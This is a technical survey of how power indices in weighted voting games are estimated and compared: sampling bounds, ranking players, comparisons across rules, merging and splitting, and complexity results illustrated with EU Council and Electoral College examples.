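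Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley introduced the sampling approach in 1960 in *Values of Large Games, IV*, a RAND memorandum on the Electoral College. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues point out in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* that this study did not formally analyse the error. In 1962, Mann and Shapley calculated the indices exactly in *Values of Large Games, VI* and again found that the system favours the larger states.

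Sampling works for any yes/no rule, with or without weights, as long as a program can test whether a given coalition wins. Sampling is unnecessary for a body like the International Monetary Fund, where exact methods are fast enough.

### Testing both players on the same draw

To estimate βᵢ − βⱼ, the difference between the Banzhaf indices of players i and j, we sample coalitions of the other players, including each player independently with probability 1/2. A sampled coalition T scores 1 if it wins with i but not with j, −1 if it wins with j but not with i, and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average score over all samples.

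For the Shapley-Shubik index, we put the other players in a random order, cut the list at a random place (either end is allowed), and let T be the players before the cut. This is equivalent to choosing the size of T uniformly at random and then choosing a random group of that size. The scoring is the same. A program that picks coalitions this way estimates the Shapley-Shubik difference, even if its author intended to estimate the Banzhaf difference.

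In the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the coalition of A alone is the only one that wins if B joins but loses if C joins. Choosing the members from A, D and E by coin tosses produces this coalition one time in eight. Putting A, D and E in random order and cutting the order at a random point produces it one time in twelve, because the cut must fall after the first player (one chance in four) and that player must be A (one in three). The exact differences between B and C are therefore 0.125 in the absolute Banzhaf index and about 0.083 in the Shapley–Shubik index.

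Estimating the two indices from separate samples and subtracting is inefficient, because most of the random variation then comes from coalitions in which both players have the same effect. In the Electoral College of the 1990s, New York had 33 votes and Texas 32, and Matsui and Matsui give their Banzhaf indices as 0.2596 and 0.2512. Estimating the difference to within a tenth of its size, with 95% confidence, takes about 45,000 draws if the same sampled coalitions are used for both states, and about two million draws per state if the samples are separate.

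### How many draws are enough

Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009), in *Approximating power indices*, worked out sample sizes for both indices from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If every draw gives a number between a and b, the probability that the average of k independent draws misses the true value by ε or more is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2k\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

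To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to take

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{(b-a)^2\,\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating a single index gives scores of 0 or 1, so b − a = 1. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 18,400 draws. Comparing two players gives scores from −1 to 1, so b − a = 2 and the number of draws quadruples to about 74,000. But in a weighted game, any coalition that wins with the lighter player also wins with the heavier one, so the score −1 cannot occur and about 18,400 draws are enough. The number of draws does not depend on the number of players, but it quadruples when the margin of error is halved.

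| Comparison, with 95% confidence | Margin | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Two players in a weighted game | 0.01 | 18,400 |
| Two players under any yes/no rule | 0.01 | 74,000 |
| Two players under any yes/no rule | 0.001 | 7.4 million |
| Atlantic and prairie province, Victoria formula, Banzhaf | 1/256 | 480,000 |
| Atlantic and prairie province, Victoria formula, Shapley-Shubik | 1/84 | 52,000 |

The error margins in the last two rows equal the gaps between the provinces, since a larger error could put the wrong province ahead. For the Banzhaf index, the bound gives about 480,000 draws, but the other eight provinces form only 256 coalitions, so it is better to list them all than to sample. The gap is hard to detect by sampling because nine coalitions favour the Atlantic province and eight favour the prairie province, a nearly even split.

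Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it assumes the scores vary as much as their range allows. Under the Victoria formula they vary much less, since 239 of the 256 coalitions score 0. The usual normal approximation accounts for this and requires about 17,000 draws, still far more than the 256 coalitions in a full list. Bachrach and colleagues avoid the normal approximation because its confidence level is only approximate, and the errors accumulate when a ranking needs many intervals.

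Their experiments show that the bound is conservative. They generated weighted games with 10 to 13 players, drew the weights from uniform or normal distributions, and set the quota between a quarter and three quarters of the total weight. They ran the sampling 10,000 times on each game. In the results they list, the estimates fell outside the margin at most 0.2% of the time, compared with a target of 2.5% or 5%. About a quarter of the prescribed draws was often enough for the Banzhaf index, and about a fifth for the Shapley-Shubik index.

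Bachrach and colleagues suggest that the Shapley-Shubik index needs fewer draws because it is less sensitive to changes in the weights. A simpler explanation is that its values are smaller. They average 1/12 with twelve players, so the score from each draw is nearly always 0 and varies little. The miss rates are averages over all the players, so the results may be worse for the strongest ones. The games were also small. With 13 players, each player can join only 4,096 coalitions, and the stricter settings required nearly that many draws, about 3,500.

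### Finding the strongest players

In a weighted game the heaviest player is always among the strongest, so sampling to rank players is useful mainly for voting rules that aren't weighted. Bachrach and colleagues estimate a separate confidence interval for each of the m players' indices, each with error probability δ/m. The probability that any interval misses the true index is then at most δ, so if no two intervals overlap, the ranking is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

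One set of draws can serve all the players. Draw a random coalition of everyone, then check for each player whether changing that player's vote would change the result. The bound for all the estimates together is

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ten provinces, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this gives about 30,000 draws in total, instead of 30,000 for each province.

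A procedure that looks only for the strongest player can drop every rival whose interval lies entirely below the leader's. Under the Victoria formula, about 26,000 draws are enough to rule out every province except Ontario and Quebec. Those two are equally influential, so no number of draws will separate them, and the procedure needs a limit.

If a program computes an ordinary 95% interval after every draw and stops when the interval excludes zero, it will eventually rank one player above another even when their indices are equal, provided separating coalitions exist in both directions. The program can limit this risk by checking only occasionally and dividing the permitted error δ among the checks. For example, allowing δ/2 for the first check, δ/4 for the second and so on keeps the total permitted error at or below δ.

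### Getting more from each random order

Shuffling the players takes time, and Mann and Shapley found a way to reuse each shuffle, the "cycling scheme" that Matsui and Matsui describe. The scheme puts all the players except i in a random order, repeatedly moves the first player to the end to get every rotation, and inserts i at every position in each rotation. With five players, one shuffle yields 20 orders.

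We can compare two players, such as B and C, in the same way. We shuffle A, D and E, take the three rotations of that order, and cut each at all four places. Only one of the twelve cuts leaves A alone in front, so a single shuffle gives the exact difference of 1/12. In larger games the result varies from shuffle to shuffle. The cuts from one shuffle are not independent, so the error bound must count them as one draw.

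Separate estimates can also put a lighter player ahead of a heavier one by chance. Matsui and Matsui correct this by choosing the most likely set of values that respects the order of the weights. In the simplest case, if the heavier player is pivotal in 60 sampled orders and the lighter in 64, the method assigns 62 to both. The correction removes an impossible ranking, but the resulting tie is not evidence that the players are equally influential.

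Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui (2021), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games*, use the order of the weights in their sampling algorithm. The algorithm draws a random ordering of the players, finds the pivotal player and swaps that player with the next lighter one. If the lighter player is now pivotal, it repeats the step with the next player down. When the lighter player is not pivotal after a swap, or no lighter player remains, it divides one point equally among the last pivotal player and everyone heavier.

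In the order C, A, B, D, E of the five-player game, B is pivotal with 70 votes. Exchanging B and C gives B, A, C, D, E, where A is pivotal instead of C, so the exchange fails and A and B get half a point each. In the order A, D, C, B, E, C is pivotal. Exchanging C with D and then D with E makes D and then E pivotal, so all five players get a fifth of a point. Each player's average score over all 120 orders equals its Shapley-Shubik index.

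The published version, *Monte Carlo Methods for the Shapley–Shubik Power Index* (2022), proves that the estimates never reverse the true order and that equally influential players get equal estimates. So if two estimates differ, the player with the higher one is more influential. Exchanging two players fails only when some coalition wins with the heavier player and loses with the lighter one in its place. Equal estimates don't prove equal influence, because the sample may have missed such a coalition.

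When all the players' indices are estimated at once, the simple method's bound on the number of orders to sample grows with the logarithm of the number of players, while the new method's bound does not depend on the number of players. With 51 players, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bounds are about 38,000 orders for the simple method and 19,000 for the new one. Each order takes about five times as much work in the new method, so judging by the bounds alone, the simple method would take less work overall.

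The experiments were more favourable. Ushioda and colleagues tested both methods on the 27-member Council of the European Union and a 51-player Electoral College. They ran each method 100 times at each of 24 sample sizes, from 100,000 to 2.4 million orders, and estimated how many orders each method needed for the same average error.

| Voting body | Player, by weight | Reduction in orders | Reduction in work, at five times the work per order |
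|---|---|---|---|
| EU Council | 1st | 25 times | 5 times |
| EU Council | 13th | 48 times | 10 times |
| EU Council | 27th | 35 times | 7 times |
| Electoral College | 1st | 2.7 times | none, about twice the work |
| Electoral College | 26th | 69 times | 14 times |
| Electoral College | 51st | 65 times | 13 times |

The largest state gains least because it has 45 votes and the next has 41, so it gets a whole point in some orders and only a small fraction in others. In the Council, four members had 29 votes each, so at least four players shared every point, which kept the largest members' scores from varying much.

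### Proving a lead and failing to prove a tie

In a weighted game, sampling a single separating coalition proves that the heavier player has more influence. If each draw has probability p of producing one, about 3/p draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one. For New York and Texas, this takes about 360 coin-toss draws.

The coalition proves a lead under both indices, whichever sampling method finds it, but one method may be much faster. On the International Monetary Fund's 2016 list, with an 85% quota, a random order gives a coalition that separates the United States from Japan about one time in ten, so 28 draws give a 95% chance of finding one. Coin tosses would need at least 130,000 draws for the same chance, because they almost never produce a coalition large enough to win.

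If we find no separating coalition in k draws, we can only put an upper limit on the share of coalitions that are separating. If that share is p, the probability of finding none in k draws is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/k. After a million draws without finding one, the 95% upper limit is three in a million. In a game with 50 players, the other 48 form about 281 trillion coalitions, so more than 800 million separating coalitions could still exist.

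More draws lower the limit but never bring it to zero. In Matsui and Matsui's construction with two large players, suppose the list has 40 numbers that split evenly in exactly one way. Of about 1.1 trillion coalitions, only the two halves of that split separate the large players. A billion draws would have about a 0.2% chance of finding either one. A sample that found neither would show, with 95% confidence, that the Banzhaf indices differ by less than three in a billion, not that the players are tied.

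### Why small differences are hard to estimate

A margin of 0.01 is an additive error, so it is the same size whether the true value is 0.5 or 0.0001. A relative error is a percentage of the true value. For relative errors, Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues (2007) state in *Computational Complexity of Weighted Threshold Games* that no fast method can approximate the Shapley-Shubik index within a constant factor unless P = NP.

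This is because such a method would identify dummies. If its estimate were always between half and twice the true value, it would be exactly 0 for a dummy and positive for any other player. The estimate would then determine whether a player is a dummy, which is an NP-complete question. The same argument applies to the Banzhaf index and to the difference between two players' indices, where an estimate of 0 would prove a tie.

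Sampling does not contradict this result, because an estimate within 0.01 of the true value can be 0 for a player whose index is one in a trillion. Estimating a small true value p to within 10% of itself with 95% confidence takes about 400/p draws, which is practical for p = 0.01 but not for one in a trillion.

Bachrach and colleagues prove limits on methods that can only check whether particular coalitions win, and these limits hold even if P = NP. In a game where any eleven of twenty players win together, a twenty-first player may be a dummy, or may turn half of the 184,756 groups of ten into winning coalitions, which gives a Banzhaf index of 0.088. A deterministic method could test 92,378 of those groups with the extra player, find that they all lose, and still be unable to tell which case holds. If the player is not a dummy, 33 random coalitions of the other twenty players have a 95%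 chance of including one that the player turns into a winner. The printed proof makes all coalitions without the extra player lose, which would give that player a veto and an index far above the stated one. The example here corrects this by letting groups of eleven or more win without that player.

If the extra player matters in only a few randomly chosen coalitions, random sampling will probably miss them all, as will any other method that checks a moderate number of coalitions. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that no method of this kind can do much better than theirs for simple games in general. Methods that use the weights can do better, as the exact algorithms do.

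Liben-Nowell and colleagues found that sampling achieves a small relative error in games where a player's contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. Their original proof contained an error, which they say Sasan Maleki's 2015 thesis resolved. But the result is of little use for voting. If two coalitions win in a voting game of this kind, the members they share must also form a winning coalition, so the game has only one minimal winning coalition. Each of its members has an index of 1 divided by their number, and everyone else is a dummy, so sampling is unnecessary.

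## Comparing a player's power under two different rules

Luxembourg had 1 of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958, and 2 of 58 after Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973. Its share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its influence on most matters rose from zero.

The 1958 rule was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because their weights were all even, so Luxembourg was a dummy. EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community* gives the weights that applied from 1973, which make the rule [41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2]. Luxembourg then had a swing whenever the other supporters had 39 or 40 votes. The four largest members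 had 40 together, as did any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg therefore had a swing in five of the 256 possible coalitions of the other members, which gives it a Banzhaf index of about 0.020 and a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/105.

These rules applied to proposals from the Commission, the Community's executive. Mayer (2018) points out in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* that other decisions by weighted voting in 1958 also needed the support of at least four of the six members. Germany, France and Italy had the 12 votes but were one member short, and Luxembourg could be the fourth. This gave it one swing out of 32. From 1973 such decisions needed six of the nine members. Luxembourg could then be the sixth if the other supporters were the four largest members and any one other, or three of those four together with Belgium and the Netherlands. This gave it eight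 swings out of 256, again 1/32. By the Banzhaf index, Luxembourg therefore gained power over the Commission's proposals, while its power in other weighted votes did not change.

### Absolute or normalised

These comparisons use the absolute Banzhaf index. Felsenthal and Machover warn against using the normalised index to compare rules, because its divisor changes from one game to the next, and give Ireland as an example.

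| Year | Rule | Ireland's swings | Absolute index | Swings of all members | Normalised index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | [45; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2] | 26 of 512 | 0.0508 | 634 | 4.1% |
| 1986 | [54; 10, 10, 10, 10, 8, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2] | 102 of 2,048 | 0.0498 | 2,222 | 4.6% |

Ireland, with three votes, became slightly less likely to decide a vote. Its normalised index rose only because the other members lost more. The index of a member with ten votes, for example, fell from 0.195 to 0.140.

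A player's normalised index can fall even when the player takes over another player's votes. In [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the player with 6 votes has 33 of the 69 swings, or 47.8%. If this player takes over a one-vote player's vote, the game becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1], and the player has 17 of 36 swings, or 47.2%. The absolute index rises from 33/64 to 34/64. Rey and Rothe (2014) show in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* that the absolute index never falls when a player takes over another player's votes.

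They also quote a 2011 paper in which Aziz, Bachrach, Elkind and Paterson argue for the normalised index. Aziz et al. accept that the absolute index better measures the chance of influencing a decision, but object that its values do not add up to 1, so it cannot serve as a rule for sharing resources. This is a good reason to use the normalised index if a company is choosing between two alliances that divide their profits in proportion to it. The company would also have to consider the size of the profits, since 4.6% of a small sum can be less than 4.1% of a large one. The absolute index is better for measuring how much say a player has.

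### Disagreement about which rule is better

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices can disagree about which of two weighted games gives a player more power, although they always rank the players within a single game in the same order. Suppose the quota in the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] rises from 51 to 67, about two thirds of the votes.

| Player | Swings, quota 51 | Swings, quota 67 | Banzhaf, absolute | Shapley-Shubik |
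|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (35 votes) | 11 | 8 | 0.6875 → 0.5 | 0.45 → 0.5 |
| B (20 votes) | 5 | 6 | 0.3125 → 0.375 | 0.20 → 0.25 |
| C, D, E (15 votes each) | 3 | 2 | 0.1875 → 0.125 | 0.117 → 0.083 |

A loses power on the Banzhaf index but gains power on the Shapley-Shubik index. At the higher quota A has a veto, but proposals pass less often, so A has fewer swings. One of A's remaining swings is with the coalition of all the other players, which accounts for 24 of the 120 orders used in the Shapley-Shubik index. A's normalised Banzhaf index also falls, from 0.44 to 0.40.

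Counting swings by coalition size can show whether the choice of index matters before any index is computed. C has two swings of size 2 and one of size 3 at the lower quota, and one of each size at the higher quota. Because C has no more swings of any size at the higher quota, its power does not increase under any semivalue. A has fewer swings of sizes 1 and 2 at the higher quota but one more of size 4, so whether its power increases depends on how the index weights coalition sizes.

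The size counts are comparable only if both games have the same number of players. If they do not, we can add players with no votes to the smaller game, which changes neither index for the original players.

### Rules that differ in only a few coalitions

If two rules differ in only a few coalitions, we can compare a player's power under them without calculating either index. Felsenthal and Machover did this for a 15-member European Union in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting* (2001). The treaty required 169 of the 237 votes and also required supporters to represent at least 62% of the population.

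The population condition blocks only 15 of the 2,707 coalitions with enough votes. All 15 are minimal winning coalitions under the rule without the condition, meaning that each would lose if any member left. When the condition blocks such a coalition, each member loses a swing and each country outside it gains one, because the coalition would win if that country joined. Every swing is worth 1/2¹⁴, or 1/16,384.

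| Members | Blocked coalitions with the member | Blocked coalitions without it | Change in swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0 | 15 | +15 |
| United Kingdom, France, Italy | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Sweden, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland | 12 | 3 | −9 |
| The other six | 15 | 0 | −15 |

The condition therefore raises Germany's index by less than 0.001 and lowers every other member's. In the version for 27 members, Felsenthal and Machover found that the condition blocks only three coalitions.

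### Why the general comparison is PP-complete

Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra prove that comparing a player's index in two arbitrary weighted games is PP-complete. They first show that the comparison belongs to PP by expressing it as a question of whether more than half of all candidates are solutions.

Suppose that both games have n players, and that the player has f swings in game F and g swings in game G. A candidate consists of a coalition of the other players and one coin toss, which makes 2ⁿ candidates. If the coin shows heads, the candidate is a solution when the coalition is a swing in F. If it shows tails, the candidate is a solution when the coalition is *not* a swing in G. The number of solutions is

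$$f + (2^{n-1} - g) = 2^{n-1} + (f - g)$$

which is exactly half the candidates plus the difference between the two swing counts. More than half are solutions if and only if f is greater than g. To compare Luxembourg's power in 1973 and 1958, we add three members with no votes to the 1958 rule. The number of solutions is then 256 + 5 − 0 = 261 out of 512, so Luxembourg had more power in 1973.

The same construction works for the Shapley-Shubik index if each candidate contains an order of the players instead of a coalition, and f and g count the orders in which the player is pivotal. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra state the construction for any two numbers that count a program's successful computation paths, where each path tests one possible solution.

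Rey and Rothe note that the argument doesn't carry over directly to the normalised Banzhaf index, because the two games have different divisors. Cross-multiplication removes this obstacle when comparing two games. If all players together have P swings in F and Q in G, then f/P is greater than g/Q exactly when fQ is greater than gP. Each product counts pairs of swings, so the construction applies to the products.

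To show that the comparison is also as hard as any PP problem, we can start from a problem that asks whether more than half of 2ᵖ candidates are solutions, that is, whether the number of solutions exceeds 2ᵖ⁻¹. If we can build one game in which a player has as many swings as there are solutions, and another in which the player has exactly 2ᵖ⁻¹ swings, then comparing the player's index in the two games answers the question.

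The translation into a game goes through a problem called exact cover by 3-sets, where we are given a set of objects and a list of triples of them, and must pick triples that cover every object exactly once. Known reductions turn any problem in NP into this one, and this one into the problem of finding a group of numbers among a₁, …, aₖ that adds up to a given total t. Both reductions preserve the number of solutions. As before, the last player in the game [t + 1; a₁, …, aₖ, 1] then has one swing for every such group. One can also choose the numbers for the comparison game directly. In [12; 10, 10, 1, 1, 1], the last player has a swing whenever the others have 11 votes, which requires one of the two players with 10 votes and one of the two other players with 1 vote. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 swings, and each further pair of equal numbers of a new size doubles the count.

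If the two games have different numbers of players, their swing counts have different divisors. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra fix this by adding players whose weight equals the quota. Such a player wins alone, so coalitions that include one add no swings for the original players. In [6; 5, 3, 2, 1], for example, the last player has two swings, and still has two in [6; 6, 5, 3, 2, 1]. Adding a player with no votes instead would leave the index unchanged but double the swings to four.

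### A separate argument for the Shapley-Shubik index

The proof for the Banzhaf index uses a *parsimonious* reduction, which turns each input of the original problem into a game in which the player has exactly as many swings as that input has solutions. Two other kinds of counting reduction are looser. In a *many-one* counting reduction, the number of solutions can be calculated from the count for the new problem, and a *metric* reduction also allows that calculation to use the original input.

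Prasad and Kelly's 1990 proof implicitly gives a parsimonious reduction to counting a player's swings. Deng and Papadimitriou gave only a metric reduction to counting the orders in which a player is pivotal. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra prove that a parsimonious reduction to this second problem is impossible, because no player in any game is pivotal in exactly seven orders.

In a game with n players, a swing with s members accounts for s!(n − s − 1)! of a player's pivotal orders. If n is at least 4, then s and n − s − 1 add up to at least 3, so one of them is at least 2 and its factorial is even. The player's total number of pivotal orders is therefore even. With three players or fewer, there are at most 3! = 6 orders, so no player in a game of any size can have exactly seven pivotal orders, as a parsimonious reduction would require for a problem instance with seven solutions.

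The comparison of two games does not need exact counts. It is enough if each solution corresponds to the same number of orders in both games. Exact covers make this possible because every cover of 3k objects uses exactly k triples. If the list has m triples, each cover gives the one-vote player a swing with k members, which accounts for k!(m − k)! orders. The remaining task is to make k and m the same for both games without changing the number of covers. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra do so with these changes to the list:

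- They add three new objects and one triple that contains them. Every cover must use this triple, so k and m both rise by 1.
- They add six new objects, two triples that cover them, and one that overlaps both and can never be part of a cover. This raises k by 2 and m by 3.
- They do the same with two useless triples instead of one, which raises k by 2 and m by 4.

For example, suppose the first list has k = 3 and m = 5, and the second has k = 2 and m = 3. Adding three objects to the first, and six objects and one useless triple to the second, gives both lists k = 4 and m = 6. Each cover now contributes 4! × 2! = 48 orders in either game, so the game with more covers gives the player the higher Shapley-Shubik index.

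Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra use a similar idea to strengthen Deng and Papadimitriou's result to a many-one reduction. They allow only lists with 3, 12, 48 and so on triples, of which a cover uses two thirds. With 3 triples, the number of pivotal orders is 0 or between 2 and 16. With 12 triples, it is 0 or at least 4! × 8! = 967,680. The nonzero ranges never overlap, so a nonzero number of orders determines the list's length, and dividing it by the number of orders per cover gives the number of covers.

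### Two players in one game

Comparing two players in the same weighted game is NP-complete, and so probably easier than comparing one player's power under two different rules, because a single separating coalition proves that the heavier player has more power.

No single coalition can prove that a player has more power in a different game, because the change may remove more swings than it creates. When the quota in the five-player game rises from 51 to 67, B loses two swings, {A} and {C, D, E}. It gains three, each made up of A and two of the small players. In a large game, the change may create and remove billions of swings, and the answer can depend on a difference of one.

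Comparing two players under a combined rule raises a similar problem, because separating coalitions may exist in both directions. No published result appears to settle how hard this comparison is. The coin-toss construction shows that it is in PP, since f and g can also be the swing counts of two players in one game.

A short construction suggests that the comparison problem is also PP-hard. It starts from a problem that Rey and Rothe prove to be PP-hard, which is to decide whether more groups of numbers from a list add up to t than to u. For example, the list could be 5, 3, 2, with t = 5 and u = 8. Each number becomes a pair of players, and X and Y are the players to compare.

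| | Pair for 5 | Pair for 3 | Pair for 2 | X | Y | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in list 1 | 105, 100 | 303, 300 | 902, 900 | 1 | 0 | 1,306 |
| Votes in list 2 | 100, 105 | 300, 303 | 900, 902 | 0 | 1 | 1,303 |

X and Y can matter only if the coalition contains exactly one player from each pair, because the hundreds put any other coalition far above or far below both quotas. Choosing the left player of a pair means including its number in the group. If the group's total is x, the coalition has 1,300 + x votes in list 1 and 1,310 − x in list 2. So it wins with X when x is between 5 and 7, and with Y when x is between 6 and 8.

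Groups with a total of 5 separate the players in X's favour, and groups with a total of 8 do so in Y's favour. Two groups total 5, {5} and {3, 2}, and one totals 8, {5, 3}, so X is ahead. All the separating coalitions have three members, so the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices agree. The same construction works for any list and any two different totals, with the extra votes of X and Y exchanged if t is larger than u. The comparison is therefore PP-complete for both indices, even with only two lists of weights. If all the lists put the players in the same order, the direction of any difference in power is known in advance, and the problem is in NP again.

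### Merging and splitting players

Players can also change the game themselves, for example by merging. Edith Elkind asked in 2007 how hard it is to tell whether two players would raise their combined Shapley-Shubik index by merging into one. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra showed that the problem is in PP and conjectured that it is PP-complete, which Rey and Rothe later proved.

Merging can be understood through its reverse, in which a player splits their votes between two identities. For each swing the original player had, the two identities together have exactly two corresponding swings.

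| Who can turn T into a winning coalition | Where the two swings occur | Value in the Shapley-Shubik index, relative to the original swing |
|---|---|---|
| Either identity alone | each identity joins T | 2(n − s)/(n + 1) |
| Only one identity alone | that identity joins T, or T with the other identity | 1 |
| Only both together | each identity joins T with the other identity | 2(s + 1)/(n + 1) |

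The extra player doubles the number of coalitions, so two swings count as much in the absolute Banzhaf index as one did before. Splitting a player in two or merging two players therefore never changes their combined absolute Banzhaf index, and no computation is needed to compare their power before and after.

Splitting in two can raise or lower a player's Shapley-Shubik index. If both identities are needed, splitting raises the index when T contains more than half of the other players and lowers it when T contains fewer. No factor in the table exceeds 2n/(n + 1), so splitting in two always multiplies a player's index by less than 2. Computer scientists call such splitting *false-name manipulation*, and it is a concern wherever people can invent identities. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives the example of two data providers who can create value only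 together. Each has a Shapley share of 1/2, but one who poses as two providers gets 2/3, and one who poses as k providers gets k/(k + 1).

In the same game, the combined absolute Banzhaf index of k identities is k/2ᵏ, which is 1/2 for one or two identities but 3/8 for three. The rule that the total doesn't change therefore fails once three players are involved. Felsenthal and Machover give an example from 1958, when France and Germany each had an index of 5/16 and Belgium had 3/16. These add up to 13/16, but a bloc of all three would have had an index of 3/4.

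Merging the three in two steps shows where the loss occurs. France and Germany together have 5/8, exactly the sum of their values. But their merger changes the rule to [12; 8, 4, 2, 2, 1], in which Belgium has only two swings out of 16. Belgium's index falls from 3/16 to 1/8, so adding it brings the bloc to 3/4. Rey and Rothe point out that whether three players gain by merging depends on whether the third player's index rises when the other two merge. This again compares one player's power in two games, but the earlier theorem doesn't cover it because the games are closely related. Rey and Rothe prove that the problem is PP-complete even if the three players have equal weights.

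Their proof gives three players one vote each and builds the rest of the game from a list of numbers. Let x be the number of groups in the list with one total, and y the number with a total that is smaller by 1. The three players then have (3x + y)/2ⁿ⁺³ each, where n is the length of the list, and (2x + y)/2ⁿ⁺¹ as one player. The gain from merging is

$$\frac{4(2x+y) - 3(3x+y)}{2^{n+3}} = \frac{y-x}{2^{n+3}}$$

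so the players benefit exactly when y is greater than x, and comparing two such counts is PP-hard.

Unlike players who merge, members of a bloc can each keep a vote on the bloc's position. Mayer considers a pact between Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to vote together in the 1958 Council. If they settle their position by a majority of their treaty weights, any two of them decide for the bloc, and any three of the four resulting players win in the Council. Luxembourg's vote decides the bloc's position half the time, and the bloc's vote decides the Council's result with probability 3/8, so Luxembourg's index is 3/16 instead of 0. Belgium and the Netherlands each stay at 3/16.

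Annexation, in which one player takes over another's votes without sharing the power, is easier to analyse. The annexing player's absolute Banzhaf index rises by the annexed player's index. The Shapley-Shubik index may rise by a different amount, but both indices rise if and only if the annexed player is not a dummy. Deciding whether annexing a single player increases power is therefore NP-complete for both indices.

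### Adding and removing players

When new members join a voting body, an existing member may want to know which of them would raise or lower its power. In *Control by Adding Players*, Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024) study whether someone can increase a certain player's index in a given game by adding at most k players from a list of possible new ones. They also study whether such additions can decrease the index, keep it from increasing, keep it from decreasing, or keep it the same. As an example, they suggest that Poland might insist that Germany's power not increase if Ukraine joins the European Union.

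This question combines a search for the right new players, which is an NP task, with a comparison of two games for each choice, which is a PP task. The class of such problems is called NP^PP, meaning NP with a solver for PP problems that can be called at any step. Kaczmarek and Rothe prove that all five goals are complete for this class, for both the absolute Banzhaf and the Shapley-Shubik index.

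The proof for increasing the Banzhaf index starts from a logical formula with n yes/no variables. The problem is to decide whether k of them can be set so that more than half of the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings of the others make the formula true. Each of the k variables has two possible new players, one for "yes" and one for "no", so adding players amounts to setting these variables. The player whose index is to be increased starts with 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ swings. If r settings of the other variables make the formula true once the k variables are set, the player gains (2ᵏ − 1)r swings.

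Adding k players multiplies the number of coalitions by 2ᵏ, so the index rises only if the number of swings grows by more than that factor:

$$2^{n-k-1} + (2^k - 1)\,r \;>\; 2^k \cdot 2^{n-k-1}$$

This is true exactly when r is greater than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is half of the settings.

Removing players can also help or hurt those who stay. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games* (Kaczmarek and Rothe, 2025) uses the example of the game [8; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1], in which a player with 2 votes has 8 swings out of 32, an index of 1/4. If the quota stays at 8, the index falls to 3/16 when a player with 3 votes leaves but remains at 1/4 when another player with 2 votes leaves.

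Choosing which players to remove is NP^PP-complete for the absolute Banzhaf index if the goal is to decrease a player's power, keep it from increasing or keep it the same. The proof is harder than for adding players. The original game already contains players for both truth values of every variable in the Boolean formula, so the player's initial index depends on the total number of assignments that satisfy the formula. Because this number isn't known when the game is constructed, extra groups of players are needed to compensate.

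| Question | Banzhaf, absolute | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|
| Do two players gain by merging? | never | PP-complete |
| Do three or more players gain by merging? | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| Does a player gain by splitting in two, with given weights? | never | PP-complete |
| Does a player gain by splitting in three or more, with given weights? | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| Can a player gain by splitting in three or more, with any weights? | PP-hard | PP-hard |
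| Does a player gain by annexing one other? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Can adding at most k players achieve a given goal? | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Can removing at most k players achieve a given goal? | NP^PP-complete for three of the five goals | open |

The complexity of removing players to increase a player's Banzhaf index, or to keep it from decreasing, also appears to be open. So does the exact complexity of splitting when the player may choose the weights of its new identities. Rey and Rothe conjecture that this problem is NP^PP-complete as well, at least if the number of identities is given in unary.

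Kaczmarek and Rothe suggest that NP^PP-completeness protects voting bodies against manipulation in practice, because programs that often solve NP-complete problems cannot handle NP^PP-complete ones. But the theorems concern games whose weights have many digits and where there are many possible choices. A union that considers admitting one to three of eight applicants has only 92 combinations to try. With weights as small as those in the Council, a program can calculate a member's index for every combination in seconds.
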